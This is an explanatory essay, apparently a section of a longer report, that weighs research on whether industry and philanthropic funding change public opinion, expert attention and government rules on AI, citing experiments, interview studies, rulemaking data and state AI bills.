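People who criticize a rival's sponsors usually assume that sponsored messages work. Researchers have tested this for public opinion, the topics experts and reporters discuss, and government policy. An effect on one does not imply an effect on the others. For example, a campaign can win over voters without changing any legislator's position, and a company can get a line of a federal rule changed without the public noticing. Most of the studies are about other subjects, such as climate change or soft drinks, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

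### Public opinion

In the 1955 speech that FEE printed, Benjamin Fairless of US Steel cited a recent poll of more than a thousand factory workers. They favoured using more new and improved machines by about three to one, but opposed more automation by three to two. Fairless argued that the two things were "really identical" and that propaganda had made people afraid of a harmless word.

Among workers with an opinion, roughly 75 percent were for new machines and 40 percent for automation, so at least 35 in every 100 must have approved of new machines but not automation. Fairless's explanation is possible, but the workers may have thought the two questions were about different things. A new machine could be a better drill, while newspapers and union leaders were using "automation" for something that replaced the worker using the drill. The poll also can't show who gave "automation" its bad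 reputation, or whether NAM's publicity had made machines popular, because the workers had been hearing from both sides for years.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that talk of AI catastrophe makes people forget the harm AI does now. Its three online experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

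The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the large number of tests they ran.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
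| Seriousness of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the complaint. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. If anything, people who had just read about catastrophe worried slightly more about everything. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than a catastrophe.

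These are good experiments, but they measure only people's immediate responses to five headlines. Months of coverage might have a different effect. The headlines also named no sponsor, so the results don't show how knowing who paid for a message affects readers.

Campaigners have reached a similar view of what worries people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which benefit from finding an effective message but have no obvious reason to favour a particular one.

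Nobody seems to have tested whether readers respond differently to an AI think tank's report when they see its list of donors. The closest evidence is about academic papers. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) described research findings to economists and to a representative sample of Americans, and randomly varied what they revealed about the author. On average, a conflict of interest cut trust in an economics paper by 30 percent. Even the most eminent economists trusted such papers 25 percent less.

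| What respondents learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received $1 million | −44% |
| The author was seeking a job with an organisation that benefits from the finding | −42% |
| The author's politics match the finding | −17% |
| A company supplied the data and could review the results | −52% |
| A company supplied the data and gave up the right to review | +12% |

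Making the author's fee a hundred times larger lowered trust by only another seven points. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that people suspect wishful thinking more than bribery. A small company grant may therefore not be worthwhile for a policy group, which would lose almost as much credibility as it would by taking a large one. Control over the results affected trust much more than the amount did, so AI companies that want people to believe outside evaluators have a practical reason to give up their rights to edit or delay the evaluators' reports.

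People distrust some interested parties more than others. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* reports two experiments in which adding the cereal maker Kellogg's to a research partnership made the research seem less legitimate, because the partnership looked less fair. Adding the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, had the opposite effect. Campaigners also have views to defend, so people may trust a group that wants stricter AI rules more than its neutrality warrants.

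Polls in 2026 found plenty of hostility to the AI industry, especially to its data centres, but people who dislike data centres may still believe what AI companies say about risk. Even a poll that asked directly about trust could not show how sponsored messages had affected it, since people may distrust an AI company because of its critics' publicity, its own behaviour or a neighbour's lost job. To measure the effect of the sponsored messages, a pollster would have to compare people who saw them with similar people who did not.

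### Experts, reporters and hearings

Climate change provides the best precedent for measuring a sponsor's effect on expert discussion. *Study looks at the role of corporate funding in climate change discussion* (Shelton, 2015) reports that the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell used a computer to analyse 20 years of writing by climate-sceptic groups, along with a network of 4,556 people tied to 164 organisations. Farrell found that corporate funding influenced the subjects the groups discussed and the language they used. Companies may also have chosen groups whose language they already liked, which could explain part of the result.

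For AI, much of the evidence comes from people who watch the process closely. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, along with people from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

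Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, or deciding what policymakers discuss, as an important channel of industry influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and control of information in 9. Influence through the news media came up in 7, as did the social or technical status of company leaders. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were important, but the interviews took place before the AI industry's election spending began.

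The interviewees gave examples of agenda-setting. Companies warn that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, or present safety and innovation as a choice between the two. They publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for laws. They also move discussions into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better than anyone else.

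Most interviewees did not believe that regulatory capture had already happened in American AI policy. The counts also depend on the method, since Wei showed each interviewee a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. They are a good guide to what well-placed people had noticed, but they don't measure how often a channel changed anything. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, whose own funding for AI work had drawn complaints the year before. Company staff might have described the same meetings, in some cases correctly, as useful technical advice.

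One channel on the list, mentioned by only one interviewee, is that companies could flood officials with more technical material than anyone can check. A later study found evidence against it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

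Tran and colleagues sorted the comments by the kind of organisation that wrote them, not by that organisation's funders. A non-profit that depends on grants from AI companies counts as civil society in their data, so the evidence it cites would lead the data to understate industry's influence.

Sponsored research can also reach officials through think tanks. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) found that government documents rely heavily on think tanks, especially when the discussion draws on influential science, and that documents from both chambers of Congress favour think tanks with matching politics. Many readers cannot apply the discount that Barrios and colleagues measured because they do not know who funded the research. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that only 35 percent of the North American think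 tanks in its survey disclosed their funders, compared with 67 percent in Asia. Eighteen of the top 50 think tanks in the United States disclosed nothing about their funding.

Counting how often reporters quote a company or how many of its executives testify mostly measures its access, not its influence. A reporter writing about a new model has to ask its maker how it works, and a committee investigating an AI company ought to call its chief executive. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, but that share does not show how many of them got what they asked for.

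### Corporate gifts and federal rules

The strongest study of policy covers all industries together, and it found an effect. A federal agency making a rule usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments, consider them, and then publish the final rule with a discussion of its reasons. An official may reasonably give an argument more weight when it comes from both a bank and a housing charity than from the bank alone, but the bank may have given the charity money.

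*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of foundations linked to large American companies. A drug company and a patients' charity will often comment on the same rules whether or not money passes between them, so the study compared each pair of company and non-profit across years to see whether they commented on the same rules more often after a gift.

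Bertrand and colleagues found that in a typical year, about 175 of every 100,000 possible pairs of company and non-profit commented on the same rule. A gift from the company to the non-profit in that year or the year before was associated with 133 more pairs per 100,000, an increase of 76 percent. The increase was 46 percent when they also allowed for years in which a company or a non-profit was unusually active. In that strictest comparison, gifts made the year after the comments had no such link, which is hard to explain if the two organisations merely shared interests.

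The researchers then compared the wording of the comments and found that, after a gift, a non-profit's comment was closer to its donor's by about 6 percent of a standard deviation, a small difference that only just passed a loose test of significance. They also looked for signs that non-profits were using a donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor, and found none.

An agency's published reasons for a rule were closer to a company's comment, by 16 percent of a standard deviation, if a recent recipient of the company's money had commented on the same rule. In these cases, agencies that regularly name commenters also named the company 33 percent more often. Both results held after accounting for what the company had spent on lobbying the agency.

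Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Non-profits may change their position for money. In one of their cases, the American Association of Pediatric Dentistry called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, then described the evidence as "unclear" after a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation. Alternatively, companies may pay for the staff time of non-profits that already agree with them. Even then, the comment misleads the official because it looks like independent support.

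The findings on the agencies' reasons need some caution, because an agency that discusses a company's argument has not necessarily accepted it. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, partly to protect themselves in court. So the 33 percent is an increase in attention, and the increase in influence is probably smaller.

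The method would also miss much of the money in the AI debate because it covers only gifts from company foundations. It would not record Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, which came from the company itself, or Dustin Moskovitz's grants, which come from a personal fortune. Research and policy organisations, the kind most active on AI, also seemed harder to sway than other non-profits, although that result was barely significant.

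Companies in the study gave about $251 million a year to non-profits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what the companies spent lobbying the agencies. In an earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times what companies' political action committees contribute in a year.

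### Why the fate of a law proves little

Bertrand and colleagues could compare thousands of rules, but a particular AI bill has only one outcome, and no one can observe whether it would have passed without industry funding against it.

Comparing how many bills pass with and without industry opposition does not show the effect of that opposition, because companies choose which bills to fight. Suppose ten state AI bills each have a 60 percent chance of passing and ten others each have a 10 percent chance. Companies ignore the ten that are unlikely to pass and spend their money fighting the other ten, cutting the chance of each to 40 percent. On average, four of the bills they fought will pass and one of the bills they ignored. Opposition from the AI industry would appear to make a bill four times as likely to become law, although it actually stopped two bills on average.

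Much influence also can't be counted. Lobbyists often want to prevent change, so when they succeed, nothing visibly happens. They make their arguments in meetings and phone calls that nobody publishes.

A law that a company supports may also have passed for other reasons. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 matched OpenAI's position and went against Anthropic's, while his signing of SB 53 matched Anthropic's. The same governor can look obedient to the industry or independent of it, depending on which company and bill one picks. Newsom also gave reasons for the veto that many people without funding from the AI industry shared.

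Documents are better evidence of industry influence than policy outcomes are. Bertrand and colleagues describe written testimonies from several non-profits in favour of a bailout for the Ohio power company FirstEnergy Solutions. Hidden data in the files showed that a lobbyist working for the company had created them all. Nobody has published similar evidence about an AI law. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps the ways AI companies interfere with regulation, which it describes as a growing threat to the rule of law. The paper is useful for knowing where to look, but it does not measure what these methods achieve.

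### Does industry money narrow the remedies?

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains that a company can fund people who sincerely prefer mild remedies, helping them publish and get promoted. This can spare the company from having to argue against a ban, because nobody proposes one. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the worry that AI companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors.

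The range of proposals on AI safety widened while industry funding grew. By the autumn of 2026 it included government approval of the most powerful models before release, powers to block dangerous models, and a general slowdown. The range might have been even wider without the funding, but nobody has evidence that the funding kept any particular proposal out of the debate.

The narrowing is easier to see by comparing proposed bills with the laws that followed. California's SB 53 left out the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required, and New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act. Companies lobbied on all three bills, but governors have their own reasons to prefer milder laws.

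The evidence that industry money narrows the range of proposed remedies is weak. The evidence that it weakens the remedies governments adopt is moderate, because the motive, the lobbying and the result are all public but evidence connecting them is missing. Researchers could look for that connection by comparing the remedies in each think tank's AI reports before and after its first gift from an AI company, with similar think tanks that received no such gifts as a control group.

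### Does it move attention between jobs and loss of control?

Critics have often said that AI companies like to talk about extinction because it distracts people from present harms, including lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one version of this argument into two claims, that talk of catastrophe increases hype and investment, and that the hype draws attention away from current harms. Either claim could be false. For example, ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then caused the worry about catastrophe, in which case the critics have the order backwards.

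Hoes and Gilardi tested the last step of this chain directly, and their results are fairly good evidence that headlines about catastrophe do not make ordinary readers care less about present harms. Institutions might still behave differently, because a reader can worry about both but a committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

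The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 suggest that legislators can consider both extinction risk and present harms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the series, covers a hearing on election deepfakes and another on the perspectives of AI industry insiders. The hearings can't settle whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, because they don't show what the committee would have discussed if no company had mentioned extinction.

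The sponsors do not fit the complaint well. Anthropic pays for research on both jobs and loss of control, and Leading the Future's backers wanted less debate about loss of control. Campaigners for safety rules may be drawing attention toward jobs. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that job losses worry voters more than extinction, a group that mainly fears loss of control has a reason to talk about jobs. Public First's committee for Democratic races is called Jobs and Democracy PAC.

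There is decent evidence against the claim as it applies to the public, but almost none either way on whether money has changed how governments or foundations divide their attention.

### Do rival funders make each other less believed?

This is the best supported of the four claims, although the evidence is indirect. Barrios and colleagues found that people's trust fell substantially when they learned of a conflict of interest, and the Kellogg's experiments also suggest that such disclosures reduce trust. AI companies, their critics and the opponents of those critics now put a good deal of effort into telling people about one another's donors, which has probably reduced trust in at least some cases.

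People in those experiments learned about the conflict from a neutral description, but in the AI debate they usually learn about it from an opponent, who may also have a sponsor. Someone who reads that METR depends on Moskovitz's money, and then learns that the accuser works for a group that takes money from AI investors, may discount the accusation as well. Nobody seems to have asked readers of Kevin Bass's post about Anthropic and METR what they believed before and after reading it.

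The effect probably also differs between audiences. Learning who funds the other side's think tanks matters little to a congressional office that already prefers those on its own side. An undecided voter, or a reporter choosing whom to call, has more reason to change their mind.

Barrios and colleagues argue that undisclosed and poorly disclosed conflicts of interest make readers suspicious of research generally, which also harms independent researchers. This could be serious in AI safety. If the public comes to believe that every evaluator is beholden to a funder, a true warning from a careful evaluator will carry less weight.

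### Does money bring safety concerns a hearing?

Some money reached people worried about losing control of AI well before most politicians took an interest. In 2016, ITIF gave its Luddite Award to people who raised existential risk from AI. By 2023, politicians were interested. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the risk came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. An editorial in *Nature* argued that the subject was getting too much attention.

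The timing is consistent with philanthropic money having had an effect. Open Philanthropy's grants for the Horizon fellows and RAND came before the summit, while the election money came too late to influence it. But the release of ChatGPT had also changed what almost everybody thought AI could do, and several leading AI scientists began to warn of catastrophe in the months that followed. Either development could have put the subject on Downing Street's agenda without the grants.

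The AI companies also helped the cause of AI safety in a way that grant records do not show, when their heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". An unknown academic with the same warning would have waited much longer for a meeting. This is uncomfortable for critics of corporate influence who also fear loss of control, because that influence probably helped their cause.

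Press coverage of a concern has some effect on opinion. Based on Hoes and Gilardi's results, a funder who pays for more of it can probably expect a modest change, at least for a while.

There is moderate evidence that funding won more attention for safety concerns, but only weak evidence that they would have had none without it. A study of the Horizon fellows in Congress could improve the evidence on both points. Horizon says it does not choose the fellows' offices, so a researcher could compare each office's AI bills and hearing questions before and after a fellow arrived, then compare the changes with those in offices that wanted a fellow but did not get one. Horizon presumably has the records needed for this comparison.
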